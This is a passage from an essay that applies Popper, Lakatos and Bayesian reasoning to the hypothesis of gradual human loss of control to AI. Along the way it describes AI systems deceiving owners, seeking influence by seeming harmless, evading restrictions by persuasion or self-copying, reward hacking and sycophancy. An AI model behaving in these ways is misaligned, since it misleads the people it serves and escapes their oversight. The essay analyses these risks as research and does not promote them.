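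Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made a similar case against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. All three critics work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs. They asked for testable predictions about earlier systems, not a hostile superintelligence as proof, and called a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They also disputed whether six kinds of recent AI misbehaviour supported the book. They compared the book's method to theology because Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about all-powerful beings that don't exist and allow for only two outcomes, successful alignment or extinction. The critics contrasted this with belief in a flat Earth, which is false but started from observations.

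These critics were all writing about sudden takeover. The slow-failure hypothesis (S) involves no all-powerful being, and its defenders argue from observed examples, such as lobbying and oil states. Barnett and colleagues even listed reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because current systems already do it. In reward hacking, an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, a small version of the proxy failures in Christiano's account.

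Barnett's 2024 comments are more surprising. He expected the main risks from AI to arise long after people had gradually handed over control and given up most of their work. He doubted that anyone could solve those problems in advance. He was fairly relaxed about this, comparing it to handing control to our children, so he did not believe in S. But he evidently didn't think a gradual loss of control was too vague to discuss.

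### What slow failure predicts along the way

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answered the charge by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but replied that chemists, for example, have strong evidence that a reaction will settle into a particular state, and that he had seen nothing comparable for AI. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually predict where it will appear in the sky before it hits.

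Believers in S cannot use Yudkowsky's answer, because S describes a path as well as an endpoint. Before people lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI has to take over a great deal of human work and governments have to become less dependent on their citizens. If neither happens, that counts against their argument. So S makes plenty of early predictions, but we still need to ask whether its rivals make the same ones.

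In the discussion of Barnett's comment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Calling X unfalsifiable means that X and some rival Y make the same predictions, so Y is just as unfalsifiable. Someone who prefers Y should admit that they prefer it for other reasons and don't expect new evidence to settle the matter. Kokotajlo suggested that critics of MIRI should say that theories of doom and theories of safety make the same predictions until it is almost too late. That would be unfortunate for everyone, but it would not make doom less plausible.

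Suppose S and the ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O) both predict that trust in government will fall next year. If it does fall, the result won't favor either hypothesis over the other. In Kokotajlo's view, a critic who calls S untestable for this reason has to say the same about O.

Martin Randall objected that this is not what falsifiability means. He imagined three theories about the sky. The first implies that it is green, the second that it is not green, and the third that it could be either. Observing the sky will contradict one of the first two, but no observation could contradict the third. That is a defect in the third theory whatever we compare it with. Kokotajlo answered that evidence could still count against even this theory. If a rival theory predicts a blue sky, and blue is only one of several colours the permissive theory allows, then a blue sky favours the rival.

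I think both were right about something, and the disagreement was largely about a word.

Randall was using Popper's sense, in which a theory is falsifiable if it prohibits something. He suggested calling theories that make the same predictions "indistinguishable", which is clearer. Two theories can both prohibit a great deal and still be indistinguishable if they prohibit the same things.

Critics can accuse S of either fault. Suppose a believer in S treats rising wages as hiding a loss of control, falling wages as the loss itself, and successful reforms as a distraction. This version of S is self-sealing, meaning that its defenders count every outcome in its favour. It is like the theory that the sky could be any colour, and its defenders have to repair it whatever O predicts.

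A more careful version of S does rule some things out, such as states continuing to serve people they no longer need. Its rival O already differs from it, because under O, AI adds little to the early problems. Good evidence that AI had caused much of the fall in junior hiring would count against O but not against S. The correctable-harm hypothesis (M) is much closer to S. Under both, we should expect AI to do damage and institutions to repair some of it, and the two differ clearly only once repairs stop working for good. The critics' first premise is therefore mostly wrong when S is compared with O and mostly right when it is compared with M, though in that case M has no distinctive early predictions either.

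Public disagreements about AI seem to follow this pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. When they paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers, the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. The opposing sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts.

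One of their comparisons is close to the dispute between S and M. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagreed about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the job losses will correct themselves without new policies. No employment figure from 2026 could settle that disagreement. The study covers a single podcast, and the models had to fill in at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions, so there may be a decisive fact that nobody mentioned. But we would expect supporters of either side to bring up such a fact if they had one.

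### Where the low prior comes from

Leaving M aside, suppose one reader gives S a credence of 30% and another gives it 2%. If everything they see over the next five years is exactly as probable under S as under O, neither credence should change. The lack of distinctive predictions explains why, but it doesn't show which reader started with the right credence. The word "low" in the second premise needs some other justification.

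The philosopher John Norton argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it, and that falsifiability is the wrong criterion. This gives critics a better argument, because if S has little support, it deserves little credence whether or not it is falsifiable. But they then have to examine the support S does have, including indirect evidence from oil states and the history of lobbying.

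Unfalsifiable predictions sometimes come true. Randall found that MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, implied that an AI can earn money and be charismatic. He thought these predictions had aged very well, although a chatbot without charisma could not have refuted the claim that some AI can be charismatic.

Barnett assigned a low prior because of the record of earlier technologies, which is a reasonable place to start. People adopted steam power, electricity and computers without permanently losing control of their governments. But according to Kulveit and colleagues, governments served people partly because they needed their labour, and none of those technologies removed that need. The record is therefore weak evidence about what governments would do without it. It should still lower our credence in S, but by less than it lowers our credence in some new disaster from an ordinary machine.

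Haggstrom calls critics who skip this step and just demand proof "vulgopopperians". They put the burden of proof on whichever hypothesis they dislike. Haggstrom did accept an unequal burden in one case. Someone had asked Dubhashi, his colleague and opponent, whether even a small chance of superintelligence by 2100 deserved attention, given the stakes. Dubhashi answered sarcastically that he also ignored the chance of a black hole appearing at CERN and destroying the world. Haggstrom replied that the physicists Giddings and Mangano had argued strongly that a disaster at CERN's particle collider was improbable, and that nobody had done the same for AI.

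The collider shows when an unequal burden of proof can be fair. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and much denser stars for billions of years at higher energies than the collider's, and the Earth and those stars still exist. After physicists had worked through the implications, anyone who still feared the collider had to find a mistake in their reasoning. It can also be fair to ask for more evidence for a hypothesis that makes many specific claims, since each claim adds another way for it to be wrong.

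For the early problems, O should have a higher prior probability. Industries captured their regulators long before chatbots existed, so a person who blames AI for the latest case should show what AI contributed. O has no such advantage over the long run, because nobody has shown that the risk from S is tiny, as Giddings and Mangano did for the collider. The closest attempt is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly and that people can intervene at many points, which gives good reasons for hope but does not show that the risk is tiny.

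Sceptics can also make their own arguments untestable. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the three sceptical arguments they considered most popular, and unfalsifiability was not among them. One was the argument from human frailty, which says that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or believing the hype. This argument is unusually relevant to S because some of their sources expect a slow-moving disaster in which existing problems gradually get worse.

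Swoboda and colleagues imagined a group of researchers who each behave sensibly, but whose results are dangerous when someone combines them. A defender of the argument can say that carelessly combining the results is also a human failing. But if defenders always answer this way, every harm from technology becomes a case of human frailty, and the claim is trivially true. A defender of O would make the same mistake by counting every effect of AI as an effect of greed or bad management.

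### Why a test may be missing

People call a hypothesis unfalsifiable for several reasons, and some of them count against it more than others.

| Problem | What prevents a test | Example outside AI | Example from slow failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untestable in principle | No possible observation would contradict the claim. | "Every head is followed by a tail sooner or later." | "Humans will eventually lose control." |
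| Untestable now | The necessary instruments or conditions do not exist yet. | Gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. | "States that no longer need human labour will stop serving their citizens." |
| Unsafe to test | The test could cause the harm. | Releasing smallpox to see how far it would spread. | Letting AI run a country for thirty years to see whether its citizens could take back control. |

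Being untestable now is no evidence against a claim. Gravitational waves were just as real in 1950, when nobody could detect them. A danger is also no less likely just because testing for it would be unsafe.

Being untestable in principle is a more serious problem, but it doesn't necessarily rule a hypothesis out. In an expanding universe there is a horizon past which we cannot see, and conditions far beyond it may be very different from those here. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, the physicist Sean Carroll rejects the objection that this idea, a version of the multiverse, is unscientific because it is unobservable. But physicists take the multiverse seriously largely because it follows from theories that they also use to explain what they can see. The claim that humans will eventually lose control needs similar support from a theory that explains something we can check.

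A defender can also use the danger of a test as an excuse. Barnett et al. illustrated the problem with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous, or may be planning to poison everyone. A poisoner would also act kindly, so kindness alone cannot rule out the plot, but without specific evidence we should think it implausible. That is correct for coworkers, because we know they rarely poison each other. We know less about AI systems, and developers have trained them to seem friendly, so we can learn little from their friendliness, and it isn't evidence of a plot.

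Of the accounts of slow failure, the cookie example best fits Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems. It has little to do with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which an AI system can do its job honestly and well and still make people less necessary.

### Could a real danger be invisible to science?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examined how both experiment and theory might fail to detect a real danger. They studied the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They called it "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. We should test this hypothesis directly only if we are already confident that it is false. Even gathering indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to any danger. Kovarik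 and colleagues therefore asked what a theoretical model would need in order to be informative about the hypothesis.

They explained their method with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will land on the Moon, and Bob expects it to miss. He argues that the rocket is pointing at the Moon's current position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves away. Alice and Bob decide to settle the matter with a model. An accurate model might need calculus, which people in their world may not have invented. A simpler one could still help them evaluate Bob's argument, but it must include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement, and the flight time. If the Moon stands still in the model, a successful landing is not evidence against Bob's argument. Even a model with all these features may be inadequate. For example, if it leaves out the Moon's diameter,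 they can't use it to tell whether the edge of the Moon will still be in the rocket's way.

Kovarik and colleagues then worked out what a model of AI extinction must include:

- It cannot treat things that people care about, such as happiness or harm, as simple built-in labels. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" is useless.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
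- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have some way around its restrictions, such as persuading people to act for it, copying itself, or doing something that its designers did not foresee.

The model must also be an honest attempt to represent reality. A rigorous proof would require experts to work out the AI's best strategy, and every feature on the list makes that harder. Experts can solve simple games that lack these features, but nobody can solve the real world, which has all of them. Kovarik and colleagues concluded that if theory is too difficult and experiments are too dangerous, extinction from AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods.

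This does not show that the danger is real, and they took no position on whether it is. Their hypothesis is about unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible in practice. They did not prove that every adequate model would be too complex to solve, and they thought researchers might divide the question into parts that simpler models could handle. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that AI will kill us has misunderstood it, because if no method can detect the danger, then none has detected it.

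Kovarik and colleagues expected systemic risks, which arise from AI's wider effects on society, to be similarly hard to study, and cited Christiano's essay for an example. They did not analyze these risks, and only part of their list seems to apply. The complexity of human goals matters a great deal for S because it is why proxies fail, but an AI's ability to dismantle physical objects matters much less.

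Applying the rocket method to Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a different list of requirements for a model. The model would have to vary how much governments and companies depend on human labour, and let that dependence affect how well they serve people. It would need to include votes, protests and other ways for people to exert influence. It would also have to let people regain lost influence, since otherwise it would assume that the loss is irreversible. Social scientists have historical evidence about each of these, but none from a society that could do without human labour altogether.

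A company could also run a small experiment by letting AI systems make most of the decisions in a few branches, checking whether staff and customers can still get decisions changed, and then trying to put people back in charge. This could show whether the early steps happen as Kulveit and colleagues expect, but not whether a whole society could reverse the same change if its competitors did not.

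Barnett and colleagues were more optimistic about learning from experience. They expected AI systems to pass through a stage in which, like Microsoft, they would be hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. During that stage, people could notice problems and correct them. This is a good reply to concerns about a sudden takeover if the stage lasts long enough. But when applied to slow failure, it assumes part of what has to be proved for M, because under S people will notice many of the problems and still be unable to correct them.

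Swoboda and colleagues raised a similar difficulty for the argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop. People have to recognise a checkpoint and cooperate when they reach it. After an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading laboratory paused. This is only one episode, and many people doubted that a pause was necessary, but Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competitive pressure to prevent correction.

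### The charge that survives

Unfalsifiability is a good reason to distrust anyone who is very confident about S or M, but not a reason to think that S is false or to prefer M, which is equally hard to refute. Barnett accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. He objected to the claim that doom was more than 80% likely without a global pause, because such confidence should come from a detailed understanding of AI, which should also make it possible to predict more than the final outcome.

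A person who says only that slow failure could happen should give a plausible mechanism. A person who gives it a probability of 80% is also saying that M is probably wrong, and should be able to say where institutions will first fail to correct a problem, and roughly when. A person who is 99% sure that institutions will cope should be able to say how quickly they will do it.

Kokotajlo agreed that falsifiability is useful for judging people. Good forecasters look for predictions on which they and others disagree and offer to bet on them, whereas fortune-tellers say only what their listeners already expect. Barnett told Kokotajlo that he wouldn't call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because they included detailed predictions about the next several years. Yet Kokotajlo described those views as a less extreme version of MIRI's. Neither side of the slow-failure debate has done well by the forecasters'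 standard so far. Kulveit and colleagues proposed things to measure without saying which results would count against their view, and Narayanan and Kapoor declined to describe the world of 2035.

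## Lakatos on protecting a theory from refutation

Suppose Kulveit and colleagues had said which results would count against their view, and one of those results occurred. For example, AI takes over half the paid work in Denmark, and the Danish government goes on doing what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues could keep their view by answering that Denmark still taxes the other half of the work heavily, that AI-written news had already shaped the opinions recorded in the surveys, or that governments need more than five years to change their habits. Any of these answers might be true.

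Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it for physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge in 1951. A theory T implies an observation O only together with auxiliary hypotheses A₁, A₂ and so on, like the homeowner's assumption that the water meter works. If O fails to appear, the reasoning goes:

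1. If T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, we will observe O.
2. We do not observe O.
3. So at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

When a prediction fails, logic alone cannot determine whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions used to derive the prediction is false. This problem also affects arguments about sudden takeover, but it is worse for the slow-failure hypothesis (S), because deriving observable predictions from S requires assumptions about labour markets, tax systems and elections.

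When a prediction fails, Bayesians divide the blame among the assumptions behind it according to how probable each was beforehand. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, looked instead at what the theory's defenders do next. He set out this standard in a 1970 paper, now the first chapter of *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978).

### Neptune and Vulcan

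By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was drifting from the path Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up an auxiliary hypothesis, the assumption that no undiscovered planet was disturbing Uranus. He calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune from the Berlin observatory, within a degree of the predicted place. John Couch Adams had made a similar calculation in England, and the two men's supporters quarrelled over the credit, but as Lakatos remarked, Newton's theory gained support whoever found the planet.

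Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. Its orbit slowly rotates, and in 1859 he showed that it rotates about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory allowed. He suggested that one or more unknown bodies were circling between Mercury and the sun. Astronomers called the supposed planet Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it.

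Before anyone looked, Vulcan was as respectable a hypothesis as Neptune, because astronomers could check for either planet by pointing a telescope at its predicted position. If Le Verrier had instead said only that some unknown influence was disturbing Mercury, he would have protected Newton's theory just as well but given astronomers nothing to look for.

### How Lakatos judged a rescue

Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory from awkward facts. He analysed science in terms of research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. It was surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses about matters such as the number of planets, the bending of light in the atmosphere and the reliability of telescopes. Under a rule Lakatos called the negative heuristic,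 scientists should change the belt and leave the core alone when a prediction fails.

A programme also needs a positive heuristic, a rough plan for improving the belt. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed sun. That model broke his own third law, so he let the sun and planet circle their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into balls, set the balls spinning and let the planets pull on one another. He knew that the early models were false and knew roughly what would replace them. He hardly needed new observations for most of this work.

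A revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts something that earlier versions and rival theories gave no reason to expect, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its revisions only accommodate facts already known, or when its new predictions keep failing. The Neptune hypothesis passed both tests, the Vulcan hypothesis passed only the theoretical one, and an unspecified "unknown influence" would have failed both. Lakatos also objected to revisions that predict something new but are unrelated to the programme's plan, because people can keep patching a theory for a long time without understanding more.

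Lakatos did not expect every revision to succeed. Each should add some content, and occasionally a new prediction should be confirmed. A research programme can survive a failed revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory without giving the theory up, and that Lakatos thought they were right to wait for a better one.

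### The hard core of slow failure

Nobody has written down the hard core of the slow-failure programme, but a fair reconstruction would contain three claims: competition pushes organisations to hand work and decisions over to AI, people lose their means of steering those organisations as this happens, and past some point they cannot regain them. Christiano and Kulveit et al. could both accept these claims, although Christiano would attribute the loss mainly to bad proxies and Kulveit et al. to the falling need for human labour. Lakatos thought that hard cores take shape slowly, by trial and error, so it is acceptable for this one to still be vague.

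The lack of a positive heuristic is more serious. Kulveit and colleagues listed things to measure, but no one has laid out a sequence of models like Newton's. Such a sequence might start with one company that replaces its staff, then add competitors, then a state that taxes them all, and then voters who can change the tax. Without such a plan, defenders answer each objection as it comes up, and they rely mostly on four answers to protect the theory from refutation.

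One claim is that prosperity hides the loss of control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wrote that people really would get richer for a while. This compares well with the Marxists, who predicted that workers would grow poorer and, by Lakatos's account, afterwards came up with a theory of imperialism to explain why they had grown richer. Christiano also gave a mechanism, which is that AI systems will get better at increasing wealth on paper because it is easier to measure than effective control over resources. He imagined investors who own shares in very profitable corporations and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded.

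This implies a new prediction, that owners' decisions should affect what happens less and less even as their accounts look better, and that the gap should be widest where AI does most of the advising. The ordinary-trouble hypothesis (O) and the correctable-harm hypothesis (M) give no particular reason to expect that. Nobody seems to have checked, so the claim is in roughly the same position as Vulcan in 1859. The phrase "for a while" weakens it, because if incomes fall next year, a defender can say that the period has ended.

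Christiano's claim about warning signs is less impressive. He wrote that if people do well at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. He made this claim in advance, and there is a mechanism for it, at least for influence-seeking systems, which gain responsibility by seeming harmless. But he also expected occasional catastrophic failures, so both a run of bad incidents and a quiet decade would fit his account. Taken by itself, the claim explains why evidence might be missing and predicts nothing that O or M does not.

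Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim about sudden takeover in *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster that people survive will involve a weaker system, and people may draw the wrong lesson from it. This argument doesn't apply to slow failure, which doesn't require such a capable system, but their comparison of AI developers with NASA does. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when a chatbot misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong.

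Christiano's defenders could use this contrast to give his claim some content. If a fix only hides a fault, the fault should come back in situations the developers did not test, and more often than faults whose causes engineers have found. An investigator could compare the two kinds of fix in a company's incident records. If the hidden faults did not come back, M would gain support.

The open timing is the weakest of the protective claims. Christiano gave four examples of proxies that come apart, involving corporations, investors, police and legislation, and in every one the bad part begins with the word "eventually". He said that the problems would be worse if AI progressed quickly, but he gave no dates. Edmond Halley, by contrast, used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return around the end of 1758, and it did. (Lakatos improved the story by claiming that Halley had calculated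 the time to the minute.)

Social forecasters can't reasonably be expected to match Halley's precision, but Christiano did give an order of events. People first repair the proxies on their own, then they need automated systems to make the repairs, and then those systems resist large-scale reform. If institutions handed their auditing and complaints work to AI and then found big reforms easier to carry out, the order would be wrong, no matter what year this happened.

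### Does public resistance count against S?

Christiano's remaining protective claim is that resistance will not work. He wrote that there may be significant populist pushes for reform, but that they generally "won't be well-directed". He also wrote that states which slow down sharply will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

Jedlička's August 2026 paper attacks the programme at this point, objecting that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He blames this partly on technological determinism, the habit of treating technology as developing by its own logic while society adjusts to it. He also blames the scenarios' reliance on systems theory, which sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and people's power to act. As noted earlier, the objection is partly unfair, but neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues give restraining forces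 a large role.

Jedlička's positive argument concerns the effects of beliefs. If enough depositors think a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, people will react to what they think AI is doing, possibly long before AI does it. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect how societies develop and use AI. A belief that humans are about to lose control could then prevent that loss.

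In Lakatos's terms, Jedlička has found a missing force. Newton's early models also left out a force, the pull of the planets on each other, but Newton did this on purpose and knew when he would add it.

People are resisting AI. Jedlička cites hunger strikes in 2025, attempts reported in 2026 to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and unions that bargain over the use of AI. He accepts that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. This resistance is not an anomaly for Christiano, who allowed for much larger movements seven years earlier, but it does not support him either. His claim that "there may be" protests is true whether or not they happen, and anyone who knew about the Luddites would have expected some.

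The claim that the protests will be badly directed is riskier, but only if someone defines "badly directed" first. Otherwise a defender of S can wait to see which protests fail and call those badly directed, which would make the claim impossible to refute. One possible definition is that a movement is well directed if it demands that people keep particular decisions, or keep the power to reverse them. The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 met that standard and won limits on how studios could use AI. It is a small counterexample, and the claim survives it because the claim is only about protests "in general". If a dozen other professions won similar limits, and their industries were still competitive ten years later, that qualification would no longer be enough to save the claim.

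The claim about states that restrict AI is better still, because Jedlička expects nearly the opposite. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and social insurance may help it absorb the shock of job losses, and that regions will diverge for a long time. Christiano would expect a region that seriously restricts AI to fall behind quickly and face pressure to lift the restrictions. Economists could compare such regions in the 2030s, but they would have to decide beforehand how strict a rule must be to count as a serious restriction. Otherwise, a defender of S could dismiss every successful restriction as too mild.

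Kulveit and colleagues have a further defence because, as Jedlička points out, they expect security forces equipped with AI to keep any revolution in check. If they are right, mass protests should succeed less often against governments that have automated their policing than against similar governments that have not. This would be a new prediction with a clear mechanism, but it would apply better to dictatorships than to countries where voters can remove a government peacefully.

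Jedlička protects his own view in much the same way. He writes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time until unrest breaks out seemingly "out of the blue", and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. His view is therefore compatible with twenty quiet years, a revolution, or a revolution that makes matters worse. He is more specific about who would fight whom. He imagines people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry could form a political bloc to defend it, and people it has displaced or excluded could organise against them. If opinion on AI in the 2030s bears no relation to how people earn their living, that part of his account will look wrong.

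### Auditing "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's programme should be judged the same way. Its hard core is that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that AI's effects depend on how people deploy it. The table applies the three questions to the main claims in the programme's protective belt.

| Protective claim | Stated in advance? | Is there a mechanism? | Does it predict anything new? |
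|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreads through society slowly. | Yes, it was central to the original 2025 essay. | Yes. Products, personal habits, organisations and laws each change at their own speed. | Yes. Changes in how organisations work should trail new capabilities by years. |
| Having access to AI is different from using it. | Yes. The 2025 guide then applied it to newer figures. | Yes. People need time to change how they work. | Yes. Hours of serious use should grow more slowly than the number of users. |
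| A breakthrough in the laboratory should not change anyone's opinion of the thesis. | The authors made this explicit in the guide. | Yes. Effects come from deployment. | No. |
| Institutions can adapt if governments build resilience. | Yes, but the authors later added that the US federal government may be too sclerotic to do it. | Yes. Courts, regulators and professions can all intervene. | Very little, because "can" also allows for failure. |

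This programme has a better positive heuristic than the slow-failure programme because it gives researchers a plan that produces work. Given any alarming new capability, a researcher looks for later steps that will delay its effects, then measures the delay. Electric motors, for example, had a delayed effect because factories took decades to reorganise around them.

It relies heavily on slow diffusion, though, so it matters what its defenders would do if diffusion turned out to be fast. Lakatos told a story about a physicist whose planet strays from its predicted path. He suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he suggests that a dust cloud is hiding the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Lakatos used the story to show that even Newton's theory may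 not rule out any observation by itself. Still, each of the physicist's excuses gave people something definite to look for.

Narayanan and Kapoor could retreat in the same way. If everyone has access to AI, they can say that few people use it seriously. If most people use it seriously, they can say that companies have not reorganised around it. If companies have reorganised, they can say that people are still in charge. The earlier replies are respectable as long as each comes with a figure that could prove it wrong. The last reply is their hard core, so they can retreat no further, and it is also the claim that S denies. Fast diffusion would therefore refute much of the protective belt without settling the main dispute.

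Their later revisions affect the programme differently. The original essay already distinguished access from use, citing a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The guide's figure for ChatGPT's "thinking" models extended that point. By contrast, their 2026 admission about sclerosis in the federal government is honest but reduces what the programme predicts, because its defenders can now attribute adaptation by American institutions to resilience and a failure to adapt to sclerosis.

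Judged on 2025 alone, this programme was ahead. It predicted slow adoption when many people expected upheaval, and the early figures matched that prediction. But those figures are old for this subject, and they are mainly evidence about O. M requires institutions to correct the harm once AI has spread, and the figures do not show that they will.

### Which facts count as new?

These verdicts depend on what makes a prediction "novel". At first Lakatos meant that it predicted a fact that nobody knew and that rival theories gave no reason to expect. By that definition, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit did not count as support for his theory, because astronomers had known about the orbit for more than half a century. Yet physicists regarded the explanation as one of his great successes.

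Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed an amendment that Lakatos accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a known fact can still count as novel if rival programmes do not predict it and nobody devised the hard core to explain it. For example, Einstein developed general relativity while working on other problems, and it also explained Mercury's orbit.

Zahar's version makes the strength of the evidence depend partly on what a scientist was trying to do, which can be hard to establish and seems beside the point. John Worrall, who co-edited Lakatos's papers, looked instead at how scientists build a theory. If they need a fact to fill in one of the theory's details, the theory's agreement with that fact doesn't support its hard core. For example, if they set an adjustable parameter after looking at the data, the theory will match the data whatever they are.

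S gets no credit for lobbying or falling trust under any of these definitions. Both were familiar long before 2019, rival accounts explain them, and Christiano used lobbying as a model for his story. Defenders of S can also choose the length of "for a while" to fit the latest income figures, and under Worrall's definition S would then get no credit for matching those figures.

Chatbot sycophancy is a better candidate for a new fact that Christiano's theory led people to expect. His list of easy and hard goals begins with the difference between persuading him of something and helping him find out what is true. Companies later trained chatbots on what users liked, and many of the chatbots became sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their mistakes. Jedlička describes this as a result of optimising for engagement or user preference, which is very close to Christiano's mechanism. Christiano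 wrote before the flattering chatbots of 2025 appeared, so their sycophancy comes close to being a new fact of this kind.

The slow failure hypothesis earns only limited credit for anticipating sycophancy. AI researchers already knew in 2019 that systems exploit whatever score they receive, so the discovery was not a complete surprise. Sycophancy is also compatible with M, as a fault that companies will eventually repair. Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as a warning sign for their own hypothesis of sudden takeover, so it can hardly favour slow failure over that. Sycophancy supports the claim that AI systems drift towards measurable proxies, but it is not evidence about whether people will permanently lose control as a result.

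### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, argued that the standard was empty because it had no time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. If its defenders can always ask for more time, the standard never gives anyone grounds to reject it.

Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do about it. He thought scientists could rationally take the risk of working on a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they didn't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. But he then gave some fairly harsh advice himself, saying that journals should generally refuse papers by people who stick to such programmes and that research foundations should refuse them money.

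The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a dilemma for Lakatos's standard. If the standard has consequences, it may lead scientists to abandon programmes that would have recovered. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that attempts to explain group differences in IQ by environment were degenerating in comparison with hereditary explanations. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen far too much between one generation and the next for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. If the standard has no consequences, it can express disapproval of a degenerating programme but cannot require anyone to abandon it. Lakatos died in 1974, and his surviving letters to Feyerabend contain threats to demolish him but no answer. The encyclopedia considers the problem still open.

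Feyerabend's objection applies especially strongly to S. S gives no date for the loss of control, and Lakatos gave no date by which a programme must succeed, so a believer could hold S for a century without a single success and break none of his rules. Defenders of M could do the same. Waiting is also riskier here than in astronomy. Nobody suffered because Mercury's orbit went unexplained from 1859 to 1915, but if S is true, people may learn this too late to act on it.

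Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by setting deadlines for predictions but not for programmes. Lakatos wanted rival programmes to keep a public record of their successes and failures. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they will record slow diffusion as a failed prediction if most large companies have rebuilt their operations around AI by 2032. Kulveit and colleagues could say the same about their own argument if, by 2040, voters have as much influence as before in the countries where AI has replaced the most labour. Neither side would have to give up its hard core immediately after a failed prediction, but it would have to explain the failure, and others could check whether the explanation predicted anything new.

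## Bayesian confirmation and how weak evidence shifts credence

Lakatos asked rival programmes to record their successes and failures, but he gave no rule for adding them up. If trust in government falls next year, people who believe in slow failure (S) will have expected it, and people who blame ordinary trouble (O) will have expected it a little less confidently. Popper would give S no credit for such an easy success, but Bayesians would give it a little and calculate how much. Their method is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763.

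### One observation and two hypotheses

A person's credence in a hypothesis before an observation is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. People can easily confuse it with the probability of the hypothesis itself. For example, someone with measles very probably has a fever, but very few people with a fever have measles.

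Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.10 in S and 0.90 in O, leaving the correctable-harm hypothesis (M) aside for now. She is waiting for a survey of trust in her government. She thinks trust has a 0.6 probability of falling if S is true and a 0.5 probability if O is true. These figures are illustrative, and reasonable people could dispute them.

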